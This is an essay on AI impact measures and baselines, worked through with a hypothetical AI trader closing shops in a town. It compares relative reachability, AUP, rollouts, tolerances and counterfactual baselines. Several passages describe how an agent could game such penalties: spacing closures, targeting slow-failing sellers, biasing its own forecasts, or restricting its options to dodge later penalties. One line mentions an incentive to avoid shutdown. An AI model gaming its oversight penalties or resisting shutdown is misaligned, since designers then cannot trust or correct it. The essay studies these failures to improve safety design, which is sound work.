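In the sum of the agent's discounted penalties, each deviation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel out except the last. If the trader uses the inaction baseline and doesn't discount, each closure adds a penalty of 1, for a total of 60. Reopening a shop would subtract 1, and the order of the closures would make no difference. Subtracting penalties also restores some of the incentive to offset, because an agent that rescues a vase can cancel its penalty by letting the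 vase break.

### The same price for every closure

These totals are the same whether or not the sixtieth closure is worse than the first. With the stepwise baseline and a linear measure, each closure adds a penalty of β. If a month of sales that closes a shop is worth more than β to the trader, the trader closes a shop every month, and if it is worth less, the trader never closes one.

A designer might want to allow the first closure but prevent the sixtieth, since a closure does more harm when few other shops are left. No single value of β does both, because any value high enough to prevent the sixtieth closure also makes the trader protect every struggling shop while the town still has plenty of them.

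Switching to the inaction baseline doesn't help, because the deviation still rises by 1, from 59 to 60. The designer would have to change the deviation measure, and the two best-known measures change the penalty in opposite directions.

### Relative reachability makes later closures almost free

To apply relative reachability (RR) to the town, a designer has to define the town's states. An obvious choice is to treat each possible set of open shops as a state. With 100 shops, this gives 2^100 states, including one in which only the bakery has closed. Suppose that the trader can cause any open shop to close, but can never cause a closed one to reopen. Undiscounted reachability is then 1 for sets that contain only shops that are still open, and 0 for all others.

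As with the vases, each closure puts half of the remaining states out of reach. The penalty for the first closure is therefore 1/2, for the second 1/4, and for the k-th 2^−k.

Discounting hardly affects the result. In Krakovna and colleagues' two-vase example, the penalty for breaking the first vase is 1/2 without discounting and (1 + γ)/4 with it, which is 0.4975 when γ is 0.99.

Unrelated closures also count towards k, since they reduce the number of reachable states. The last shop that the trader closes is the town's seventy-second closure, and it adds a penalty of 2^−72, or about 2 × 10^−22. The trader's total penalty for its 60 closures is about 0.97, of which 0.94 comes from the first four.

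A trader deterred by the penalty for its first closure will never reach the later closures, which have small penalties. But this protection weakens even if the trader does nothing. Suppose it closes no shops for five years while the 12 unrelated closures take place. The penalty for closing its first shop would then be 2^−13, which is 1/4,096 of what it would have been at the beginning, although 88 sellers are still in business and each one's livelihood matters as much as before.

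The other baselines don't solve this problem. With the starting-state baseline, the RR deviation reaches 0.9998 after ten months, when 12 shops have closed, and it can never go above 1, so it is practically the same for a town that has lost 12 shops as for one that has lost 72. With the inaction baseline, the deviation is about 0.94 after four months and then halves with each unrelated closure, apart from a small contribution from the trader's new closures. By month 60, the trader has closed 60 shops, but the deviation is about 0.0002, so its penalty is far smaller than it was after closing one.

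The problem comes from giving equal weight to every combination of shops. Most of the 2^100 combinations don't matter to anyone in the town, but each seller cares a great deal about their own shop. As with the hundred vases, a designer can fix this by tracking one condition per shop, which makes RR a linear measure. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, and perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. The penalty for the sixtieth closure would then depend mostly on the weights.

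### Attainable utility preservation makes later closures more expensive

For attainable utility preservation (AUP), suppose the trader has one auxiliary goal for each seller, which is to buy something from them. Each goal's Q-value is 1 if that seller's shop is open and 0 if it is closed. In month 1, doing nothing would leave the trader able to achieve all 100 goals, so SCALE is 100. Closing a shop changes one Q-value by 1, so PENALTY is 1 and the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE is 1/100.

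By the start of month 60, only 30 shops are open, and one of them is about to close for unrelated reasons. If the trader does nothing, it will be able to achieve 29 goals. Closing another shop still changes one Q-value by 1, but the ratio is now 1/29, about 3.4 times the ratio for the first closure.

The table compares these results with the share of the original 100 sellers that the trader puts out of business. All three columns use the stepwise baseline and leave out the factors β and λ.

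| Closure by the trader | Share of original sellers | RR over sets of shops | AUP with SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Month 4 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.010 |
| Month 12 | 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.011 |
| Month 30 | 0.01 | 0.00000000001 | 0.015 |
| Month 60 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.034 |
| Sum over all 60 months | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.04 |

AUP comes closest to what a designer would want here. It penalizes slow displacement more than sudden displacement. If the trader closed 60 of the 100 shops in a single month, the penalty would be 60/100, or 0.6, but closing them one at a time brings a total penalty of 1.04 because SCALE shrinks as the shops close.

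The rising penalty could also stop the trader eventually. Suppose that λ is 0.67 and that closing a shop is worth 0.05 to the trader. The penalty is 0.0067 for the first closure and about 0.023 for the sixtieth, so the trader goes ahead with both. If it carried on after the five years, it would stop when 13 sellers were left, because the penalty for closing another would be slightly more than 0.05. With a constant penalty of 0.0067 per closure, it would never stop.

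Turner and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this effect in their grid worlds. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. The trader would face the same penalty, the full λ, if it closed all the shops at once or closed the last one.

However, the penalty rises because few shops are left, regardless of why there are so few. A trader that arrives in a town that has always had 29 sellers receives a penalty of 1/29 for its first closure. That may well be reasonable, since sellers in a small town have fewer alternatives, but it means that AUP responds to scarcity and does not record what the trader did earlier.

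The effect also depends on the list of auxiliary goals. If the trader has 900 other goals that the closures don't affect, each with a Q-value of 1, the penalty is 1/1,000 for the first closure and 1/929 for the last, so it barely rises. It doesn't rise at all in versions of AUP that divide by the number of goals, as Turner's group did in its later experiments. Tong and colleagues also average over the goals but count only negative changes, so with one goal per seller their penalty would be 1/100 for every closure.

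### Ignoring small effects

A designer may ignore small deviations so that the trader can sell a loaf of bread without a penalty. Naiff and Goel use the term impact tolerance for a level of deviation below which an agent's effects are acceptable. They see this as one reason why teaching an AI about impact may be easier than teaching it everything people value. The measure has to be accurate only for effects below that level. For larger effects, it only has to be good enough to steer the agent back, and it can safely exaggerate them.

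Suppose the trader's designers apply a tolerance to each action, ignoring any deviation below 2, because a town of this size can easily lose one shop in a month. With the stepwise baseline, the deviation is 1 in every month, so the trader incurs no penalty for closing 60 shops. If it closed two shops in the same month, it would incur a penalty of 2, so it also has a reason to space its closures out.

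The same tolerance has almost no effect under the other two baselines, because the deviation from each keeps growing. It removes only the first month's penalty, leaving 1,829 of the 1,830 points under the inaction baseline and 2,171 of the 2,172 under the starting-state baseline. The loss goes entirely unpenalized only when designers apply the tolerance to a baseline that resets with every action.

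Dividing the trader's work into smaller actions makes this worse. Suppose the designers treat each sale as an action and measure deviation as the expected number of closures. If each of 2,000 sales raises the bakery's chance of closing by 1/2,000, each has a deviation of 0.0005. The deviations add up to one expected closure, but a tolerance of 0.001 would hide them all. A designer who sets the tolerance by asking whether a single sale could do noticeable harm would probably choose an even higher value.

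The deviation measure determines which closures a tolerance hides. With RR over sets of shops, a tolerance of 0.001 hides every closure by the trader from month 9 onwards and leaves only the earlier ones in the record. With AUP, a tolerance of 0.02 instead hides the first 42 closures, and the penalties start in month 43, when 50 shops would be open if the trader did nothing. This works as a crude lower limit on the number of sellers, but only because SCALE happens to shrink as sellers disappear.

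### The self-torturer

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in one person's choices. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who agrees to wear a medical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting sends slightly more electric current through his body than the one below, but he can't feel the difference between neighboring settings. Every week he can stay where he is or go up by one setting, but he can never go back down. He gets $10,000 each time he goes up.

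Each week he has a good reason to take the money, since he will feel no worse. If he always takes it, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes his preferences as a loop. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst.

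The stepwise baseline resembles the man's weekly comparison between neighboring settings. Quinn also lets him try all the settings at the start of each week, so he can compare his current pain with how he felt at 0. He can then tell how much his pain has increased, but he still feels no difference between his current setting and the next one. The trader is in much the same position under the inaction baseline with a linear measure. The deviation includes all 59 shops it has closed, but closing the next one adds the same penalty as each earlier closure did.

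White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, sets two conditions for a solution. First, it has to accept that the man could reasonably take the higher setting and the money if he faced only a single choice between two neighboring settings, and explain why a series of such choices is different. Second, it has to explain what goes wrong every time a well-informed person with these preferences goes all the way to 1,000. These conditions resemble the two tests that an impact measure has to pass in the town.

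The most common solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. White objects that this doesn't cover a man who never makes a plan. He assumes he will stop in time, takes the money every week and ends up in agony. He has clearly gone wrong, even though he has broken no plan. White instead judges each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not the man adopted one.

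For the trader, such a plan might be to leave at least 60 sellers in business. A designer would have to build this minimum into the penalty, because the stepwise baseline does not record that there were originally 100 sellers.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) locate the mistake in the whole series of choices. They compare the man's wish for a fairly painless life to the project of writing a good book. No particular hour of work is necessary for the book, but an author who skips every hour will never finish it. Similarly, the man can fail to get the life he wants although none of his weekly choices is irrational by itself. If the same is true of a town that wants to remain a place where people can make a living by selling, an impact measure that evaluates one action at a time may penalize none of them.

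Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this argument fails for the self-torturer and for most vague projects. He says it can't succeed if such projects are just examples of the sorites, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. On that view, the town's difficulty would be an ordinary problem of vagueness, since nobody can say exactly which closure stops it from being a market town. A designer could reasonably pick a roughly right number, as lawmakers do with speed limits.

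Unlike Quinn's self-torturer, who can't feel any single step, a seller who has to close certainly feels it, and a measure that counts sellers records each closure as a loss. The customers are more like the self-torturer. Each time they buy from the trader, they save a little money and notice no change in the town, but after five years they may find they would rather have kept the shops.

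## Can looking further ahead repair the stepwise baseline?

The figures for the town assumed that a shop closes in the same month as the sales that ruin it. Most shops last longer. An owner who has lost her customers may live on her savings, put off repairs and borrow from relatives before she gives up. The stepwise baseline misses such delayed effects because it compares two worlds that differ only in the agent's latest action, and effects that appear later are not part of that comparison.

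Researchers try to fix this by forecasting the effects of each action. If the forecasts extend far enough ahead, the monthly penalties add up to the whole loss. But such forecasts are hard to make for a market. With the usual ways of counting, even perfect forecasts give the trader no reason to repair harm it has already set in motion.

### Losses that arrive late

Krakovna, posting as Vika, gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. Right after the drop, the vase is intact whether or not the agent let go of it. By the time it shatters, the agent has moved on to other actions, and skipping the latest one would not save the vase. At every step, the vase's condition is the same in the actual world and in the baseline, so the agent never incurs a penalty for breaking it.

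Suppose every seller in the town has enough savings to live on for six months. The trader still takes one more shop's customers each month for 60 months, and these customers don't come back on their own. But the shop that loses its customers in month 1 now closes in month 7, and the last of the 60 closes in month 66.

If the bakery is the first shop to lose its customers, it is still open in both worlds in month 1. In month 7 the baker's savings run out, and she closes even if the trader makes no sales that month, so the bakery is closed in both worlds. The same happens with the other 59 shops, which makes the stepwise penalty 0 in every month. With a six-month delay, the monthly penalties therefore add up to 0, whereas they added up to 60 when closures were immediate.

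A designer could shorten the delay by counting something that changes sooner, such as the number of customers each seller has. But the measure would then penalize the trader whenever someone switched shops, even though this is a normal part of trade.

### Inaction rollouts

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. For the trader's sales in month 1, it works like this:

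1. Start from the town as it is after the sales, and forecast the following months on the assumption that the trader does nothing more.
2. Start from the town as it would be if the trader had skipped month 1, and forecast the same months on the same assumption.
3. Compare the two forecasts.

The bakery closes in month 7 in one forecast and stays open in the other. The trader therefore incurs the penalty in month 1, when it can still decide against the sales.

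The penalty depends on how far ahead the designer compares the forecasts. Krakovna and colleagues point out that Turner's group compared them at a single later time step. This is simple to compute but leaves out anything that happens afterward. If the trader's designers compare the forecasts three months ahead, the bakery is still open in both and the penalty is again 0, but at six months the penalty is 1.

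Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the forecasts at every future step and give later steps less weight. They replace the value V of a state with its rollout value:

rollout value = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γ^k · V(the state k steps ahead)

V can be the reachability of some state or the agent's ability to pursue some goal. Here, let V be 1 while the bakery is open and 0 once it has closed. The weights add up to 1, so a bakery that stays open forever has a rollout value of 1. If the bakery closes six months from now, the rollout value loses the terms from k = 6 onward, and their weights add up to γ^6. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for ruining the bakery is therefore about 0.53.

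| How the designer compares the two worlds | Penalty for each closure | Total for 60 closures |
|---|---|---|
| Now, without a forecast | 0 | 0 |
| Three months ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Six months ahead | 1 | 60 |
| At every future month, with γ = 0.9 | 0.53 | 32 |

If all sellers had six months of savings, the designer could make up for the discount by raising β. But their savings differ, and the penalty is 0.9 for ruining a seller with one month of savings and only 0.08 for ruining one with two years. A trader that can choose has a reason to pick the sellers who will take longest to fail. It also has a reason to work slowly, since a closure that takes a year brings a penalty of 0.28.

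### Why full forecasts add up to the whole loss

Suppose instead that the forecasts are undiscounted and all run to the same date, late enough for every effect to have occurred. In the town, the end of month 66 is late enough. Let W_t be the number of sellers still in business on that date if the trader acts for t months and then does nothing.

If the trader never acts, unrelated causes close 13 shops by then, so W_0 is 87. Each month of trading removes one more shop, assuming the unrelated causes never affect a shop the trader has already ruined. W_1 is therefore 86, W_2 is 85, and W_60 is 27.

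The stepwise comparison in month t is a comparison between two of these numbers. In the baseline, the trader has acted for t − 1 months and then stops. In the actual world, it has acted for t months and then stops. So:

penalty in month t = W_(t−1) − W_t

Adding up all 60 penalties gives:

(W_0 − W_1) + (W_1 − W_2) + … + (W_59 − W_60) = W_0 − W_60 = 87 − 27 = 60

Every number between W_0 and W_60 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. This leaves the difference between the town without the trader and the town with it, which is the inaction deviation on the chosen date. The stepwise baseline changes every month, but the total still includes each month's effect. The AI Alignment Forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* suggested a similar comparison between simulations in which the agent stops at different steps, aiming to count each side effect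 exactly once.

The forecasts cancel only if they all end on the same date. If the forecast window moves forward with the trader, the number added for month 1 and the number subtracted for month 2 refer to different dates. The six-month window in the table gave the right total only because every closure took exactly six months and was permanent.

The designer must also subtract the numbers without rescaling them. AUP divides each month's difference by that month's SCALE, which is why its ratios could add up to 1.04 in a town where the trader had closed 60% of the shops.

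Gains have to count as negative penalties. If the measure ignores them, a shop that the trader ruins and later saves still adds to the total, which can then exceed the inaction deviation but never fall below it. But if gains are subtracted, the trader could cancel the penalty for ruining a shoe shop by talking an elderly baker out of retiring, since that would raise the number of sellers by one. A designer can prevent this by counting only the shops that would have stayed open without the trader.

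Finally, the forecasts must not be consistently too high or too low. W_1 is used in the calculations for both month 1 and month 2, and it cancels out only if its value is the same in both. Suppose that in month 1 the trader fails to foresee the bakery's closure, so it puts W_1 at 87 and incurs no penalty. In month 2 it learns that the baker is living on her savings and corrects W_1 to 86. The month 2 comparison uses the corrected figure as its baseline, so the penalty covers only the shop that the trader ruins in month 2, and the bakery is left out of the total. Random errors tend to even out, but a trader that is always too optimistic can leave out most of the loss.

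### Distance-impact penalties

A similar cancellation explains why the total of the penalty by Griffin and his co-authors, which they call a distance-impact penalty, depends only on where the agent ends up. Naiff and Goel give the total as:

γ^T · d(final state; its baseline)

Here T is the number of steps. Unlike the full forecasts, this penalty compares the two worlds as they are at each step. At the end of month 60, six of the sellers whose customers the trader has taken are still living on their savings, so the final deviation under the inaction baseline is 54. The designer would need a forecast at the end to count those six as well.

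The factor γ^T also reduces the penalty for agents that run for a long time. With γ = 0.996 per month, the 54 closures count as about 42 when the trader compares plans at the start. With γ = 0.9, they count as about 0.1. If the trader runs forever, the factor shrinks to zero, and the penalty no longer affects which policy is best.

This follows from a known property of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to make learning easier. Extra rewards of this form cancel out over a long enough run, so they leave the best policy unchanged. *All's Well That Ends Well* builds on reward-shaping results, and its experiments use grid worlds in which the agent has a task to complete. An AI trader has no natural end to its work, so its designers would have to set dates for a final count.

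### How far a forecast can reach

Six months is a short time for a baker, but a trader that acts once a minute takes about 260,000 actions in that time. Turner's grid-world agents planned nine steps ahead, which for this trader would be nine minutes. Discounting with γ = 0.996 per action gives an effect that arrives a day later a weight of about 0.003. To give a closure six months away the weight of 0.53 from the earlier example, γ would have to be about 0.9999976.

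Longer forecasts are vulnerable to chance. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger can change the weather enough to alter which children people conceive, so almost any action has enormous long-term effects. Two simulations of the town that differ by one loaf of bread might have different shops open after five years, for reasons unrelated to bread. Lindner and colleagues warn that in such environments an agent either does nothing, because every action appears to have a huge impact, or has such a weak penalty that it can cause real damage. They suggest comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances rather than two particular futures.

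For the town, that would mean comparing the expected number of sellers with and without a sale. Averaging removes the effect of luck, but the difference to be estimated is very small. If 2,000 sales together close a bakery, the forecaster has to detect a change of 1/2,000 in the bakery's chance of closing.

The agent may also have a reason to forecast badly. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent judges its impact using its own model of the world, so it can lower its penalty by changing the model instead of its behavior. For example, the trader would get a lower penalty if its model assumed that customers are loyal and bakers have large savings. In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem.

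### The door and the red light

Even with perfect forecasts, an agent may have no reason to prevent a harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a formal version of the open-door example, in which the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the front door open on its way to the store.

When the agent opens the door, the forecast assumes it will do nothing more. In that forecast the door stays open and the vase breaks, so the agent is penalized for the vase immediately. Once it is outside, doing nothing would still leave the door open, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline, and the agent can walk away without further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent has no incentive to do it.

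In another example from Vika, an agent drives along a straight road with a pedestrian crossing. After it accelerates, the car keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops at the crossing. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome, so the agent would probably incur a penalty for stopping. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake.

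The same thing can happen during the baker's six months. Suppose the trader takes her customers in month 1 and could still save her in month 3 by giving them back. The table shows the trader's penalties if it returns them, using full forecasts and three ways of counting.

| What the measure counts | Month 1 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only, as in RR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every change, as in AUP | 1 | 1 | 2 |
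| Losses minus gains | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the trader lets the bakery fail, the total is 1 in all three cases. Saving the baker therefore leaves the penalty unchanged under RR and doubles it under AUP. The trader has a reason to save her only if the measure subtracts gains.

Subtracting gains also makes the monthly penalties add up to the inaction deviation. The agent would then have the same incentives as one that incurs that penalty once, at the end, so the stepwise baseline would make no difference to its behavior. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting only because it gives no credit for undoing earlier actions, and for the same reason it gives the agent no incentive to close the door.

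Lindner and colleagues propose changing the forecast instead, so that it predicts what the agent would actually do next under its current policy. They object that an inaction rollout doesn't let the agent finish what it has started. For example, a robot that jumps can't plan its landing, because the forecast assumes it does nothing once in the air. Forecasting the agent's current policy would solve the door problem, since the agent would incur a penalty for the vase only if it planned to leave the door open.

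In the town, however, this change would count the same closures many times. In month 1, the designer would compare a trader that never acts with one that carries out its whole plan, so the penalty would be 60. In month 2, it would be 59, because one shop has already closed in either case. Over the five years, the penalties would add up to 1,830. This is the same total as with the inaction baseline and immediate closures, except that the latest closures are now counted most often instead of the earliest.

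### When doing nothing causes harm

All of these forecasts depend on what it means to do nothing. When a car is on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the designer compares spilled coffee with that crash. Naiff and Goel extend this problem to any task where a sudden interruption does harm.

A trader can have the opposite problem, where its business continues even if it does nothing. Suppose that in month 1 it launches an online store that takes orders, restocks and sets prices automatically. The store ruins one shop a month for 60 months without any further action from the trader. From month 2 onward, the store is running in both worlds, so the penalty is 0.

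A full forecast still gives the right total, but the whole penalty of 60 comes in month 1, so the forecaster must predict at the launch what the store will do to the town over five and a half years. A forecast that ends after the first year includes the six closures from month 7 to month 12 but leaves the other 54 out of every comparison. If the trader shut the store down in month 2, it would save 59 shops. With a full forecast, the trader would get no credit under a measure that counts only losses, and a penalty of 59 under one that counts every change.

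The inaction baseline can fail in the same way. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. Similarly, if an owner hands a running store to an AI trader, the store and all the closures it causes are also present in the world where the trader never acts.

Researchers disagree about what the default should represent. Lindner and colleagues want a policy that is known to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that it should represent what would happen anyway, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes. That reasoning works for a flood or a retirement but is harder to accept for a store that the trader itself launched. One solution is to define doing nothing as closing the store after filling the orders it has already accepted.

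Others have suggested defaults that involve more than inaction. In the comments on Vika's 2020 post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that leaves every decision to a human. If a human ran the store in the baseline, some local shops might still close, and the trader would be penalized only for additional closures.

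### Returning to the inaction baseline

In 2020 Krakovna stopped recommending the stepwise baseline. She and her colleagues proposed returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The reward would specify which results of the task should last, and the penalty would cover everything else.

In the conveyor-belt test, Krakovna and colleagues would replace the one-time reward for rescuing the vase with a reward at every step the vase is intact. If that reward is 3 points per step and the penalty for differing from the baseline is 1, the agent loses a net 2 points for every step after the vase breaks, so it leaves the vase intact. It would also close the front door, because the reward doesn't depend on the door being open.

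The 2020 paper combines the inaction baseline with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. The agent gets no extra credit for tasks that would have become impossible if it had done nothing. In a world without chance events, this gives the same incentives as RR, and the paper proves that it creates no incentive to interfere. In grid-world tests, the exact version avoided both interference and side effects. A version that estimated the values with a neural network was less reliable. In the hardest world, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. None of these tests included a delayed effect like the one in the door example.

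Krakovna also suggested a hybrid for cases where designers can't write such a reward. The inaction baseline would restart from the current state whenever the agent earned its task reward. This requires rewards to be rare, because a trading agent that earned something on every sale would restart its baseline each time, which is almost the same as using the stepwise baseline.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward:

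- Finished tasks can still have harmful side effects. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore those effects.
- Many tasks have no finished state. The agent collects rewards throughout its work.
- An agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The lack of a finished state is the most serious problem for the trader, whose sales never end. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of a completed task, which the agent should leave alone, from other effects, which it may undo. They note that this works only for tasks with a clear goal. In the town, it could also protect the wrong things. Cheaper bread and the baker's closure are both consequences of the trader's sales, so the trader would leave both alone.

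Krakovna acknowledged a similar difficulty on AXRP in 2021. An agent that builds a nuclear power plant should clean up the pollution, but one that finds a cure for cancer shouldn't then prevent people from living longer. She agreed that it is hard to list all of a task's good consequences in the reward, and said that separating them from side effects might require information about human preferences. She still thought the stepwise baseline was the wrong choice but had no good replacement for it.

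### Paying to limit one's own choices

Stuart Armstrong found that the stepwise penalty can also make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. In his example, a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button, and its penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red one. The shortest path to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the penalty changes along the way. If the robot can prevent itself from moving south for long enough, it incurs one penalty for doing so and can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty. It had no reason to go south, and it gives up the option only to change what the measure compares.

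An AUP trader whose auxiliary goals are to buy from each of the town's sellers could do something similar by signing a contract that forbids it to buy from any of them. It would be penalized for signing but not for shops closing later, because it would already be unable to buy from them.

Armstrong found that the starting-state and inaction baselines allow the same trick, so it doesn't depend on the stepwise baseline resetting after every action. He traced the problem to measures that calculate the best the agent could do, because their results depend on which actions are available to it. A penalty that counts the shops still open doesn't depend on what the trader can buy, so signing the contract wouldn't lower it.

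## What happens if the comparison is with a world without the AI?

The inaction baseline has several advantages for a town that slowly loses its sellers. After five years, the deviation from it is the 60 shops the trader closed, excluding the 12 that closed for other reasons, and finding it doesn't require adding up old penalties. The deviation also doesn't depend on how finely the designers divide the trader's work into actions. A shop that takes six months to fail is counted when it fails, even if nobody predicted the failure.

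The inaction baseline can also count shops that never open. Suppose a baker's assistant would have opened her own bakery in the third year, but gives up the idea when she sees the trader's prices. A list of closures would miss this, because no shop closed. But the town without the trader has one more bakery than the real town, and a measure that includes new shops records the difference.

Conservation scientists have argued for the same kind of comparison. The effect of protecting a forest depends on how much of it would have disappeared without protection. Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014), in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, point out that people often look instead at how much is still standing. If the forest was already shrinking, protection that slows the loss is a success, even though the forest is smaller than before.

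### An AI that nobody switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which the AI never starts. To make that world a real possibility, they send the AI's start signal along a wire through a noisy place, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. As usual, the AI maximizes its task reward minus a weighted impact penalty, R. They cap the task reward but not R, so success at the task can't outweigh an enormous impact.

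One of their ways to calculate R is to describe the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one complete set of values for these facts, then

R = the maximum, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

R is therefore the largest difference that starting the AI makes to the probability of any outcome on the list. Suppose the town's designers track only whether at least 50 sellers will be in business five years from now. If the probability of this is 0.99 without the trader and 0.01 with it, R is 0.98.

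Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings, so a world where nobody switched on the AI differs from one where the AI is running but does nothing. Suppose a bank refuses to renew a shoe shop's loan because it hears that an AI trader has arrived in town. The bank would refuse even if the trader were idle, so a comparison with an idle trader doesn't count the lost loan. Armstrong and Levinstein's version does count it, because it compares with a world where the AI was never switched on. They would hide the AI in a sealed box to keep such effects small, but a trader has to deal with the public.

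Their version has its own difficulty, which they mention in a footnote. If the signal failed, people would probably try to switch the AI on again. The world without the trader would then be one where it starts a day late, so the deviation would be close to 0. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest preventing the AI from taking such later attempts into account. The designers still have to decide whether to remove this one program, every copy of it, or all AI traders from the imagined world.

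### The imagined town drifts away from the real one

Nobody can visit the town without the trader, and each year it gets harder to say what it would be like.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose the trader does no harm, and accidents and retirements close 12 of the 100 shops in five years, with or without it. The 12 shops may not be the same in both towns, because a slightly different stream of customers and vans is enough to change who catches an illness or whose kitchen catches fire. If chance picks the 12 separately in each town, about 11 shops on average will be open in the imagined town and closed in the real one. After 20 years, with 48 closures in each, the number will be about 25. A measure that compares the towns shop by shop will count all of these closures as harm done by the trader.

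Lindner and colleagues raised this problem for chaotic environments, where they feared an agent would either do nothing or escape any useful penalty. They think it matters most when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, which an agent needs for nearly every task. An agent that avoids firing a weapon because the consequences are unpredictable can still do its job, but a trading agent can't do its job without selling. Better forecasting makes the problem worse because a more capable agent can predict more of the differences each sale will cause.

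Counting the total number of sellers removes most of the noise, because both towns have lost 12. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent forecasting demand for an online shop does better with broad totals than with a model of every customer. But a total hides a lot, and would not change if ten betting shops replaced ten bakeries.

Armstrong and Levinstein deal with luck by counting only the changes that someone could predict. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins. The effect is large, but they don't want to call it high impact, because any number of small things could have changed the result.

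Over a long period, this rule can hide real losses too. When the trader looks 30 years ahead, it has to allow for new roads, recessions and new kinds of shop. It might give the town a 0.6 chance of having at least 50 sellers without it and a 0.4 chance with it. R then falls from 0.98 in the five-year forecast to 0.2, only because the forecaster knows less about the town with or without the trader. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this blurring helpful because it separates small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. It works well for breakfasts, but if a trader ran for decades, its distant effects would fade out of the penalty.

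Designers who look back after 20 years can count the sellers in the real town, but they still have to estimate how many there would have been without the trader. They might estimate 52, give or take 30. If the real town has 25, the trader could have caused the loss of anywhere from 0 to 57 sellers. Bull and colleagues make the general point that a counterfactual is always less certain than a fixed baseline, because it needs a prediction as well as a measurement.

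### Undoing changes that people rely on

The trader could do harm by acting on even a perfect estimate. Under the inaction baseline, as Naiff and Goel describe it, an agent should reverse its past effects as far as possible, whatever harm the reversal does. The robot that put a rescued vase back on the belt is a small example.

Suppose the trader starts delivering medicines in its first year, and the town's pharmacy closes in the second. By the tenth year, some residents have sold their cars, and others have moved far from any shop. The town now differs from the world without the trader in two ways: it has the deliveries, and it has no pharmacy. The table shows the trader's deviation before and after it withdraws the service, assuming no pharmacy opens in its place.

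| | Counting every change | Counting only losses | Counting whether residents can get medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy closed, deliveries running | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pharmacy closed, deliveries withdrawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A measure that counts every change halves the penalty when the town loses its only source of medicine. With β at 1, the trader would withdraw the service once its profit from deliveries fell below 1 a month, while an ordinary business would continue as long as it made any profit. Counting only losses removes this incentive to withdraw but doesn't give the trader one to stay. Only the last measure penalizes withdrawal, because it is based on what residents can do, regardless of who makes that possible.

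The danger is greatest when designers add the penalty late. Naiff and Goel mention agents that had a large impact before they began taking impact into account. If the town's trader ran for ten years without a penalty and then received one, the penalty would count ten years of deviation on the first day, and the trader would start dismantling whatever was easiest to dismantle.

A designer could stop counting old changes on the grounds that people have adapted to them. But if each closure stopped counting after 12 months, the deviation for a trader that closed one shop a month would rise to 12 and stay there, even as it closed more shops. People come to rely on changes over the same years in which losses accumulate, so any expiry date that protects the changes they rely on would also leave some of those losses uncounted.

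### Baselines that assume decline

Since closures from other causes don't count, anyone who benefits from a low penalty has a reason to predict many of them.

Environmental regulators have faced this problem with biodiversity offsets. When a developer clears habitat, an offset scheme requires it to protect or improve habitat elsewhere, usually so that there is no net loss. (This is different from offsetting by an AI agent.) Protecting a healthy forest adds nothing unless the forest would otherwise have declined, so the credit the developer gets for protecting it depends on an assumed rate of decline.

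Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015), in *Locking in loss*, examined the rates of decline assumed in offset policies across Australia. The policies implied losses of up to 4.2% a year, and on average the assumed decline was more than five times as steep as recent losses of woody vegetation. Few policies stated their baseline explicitly.

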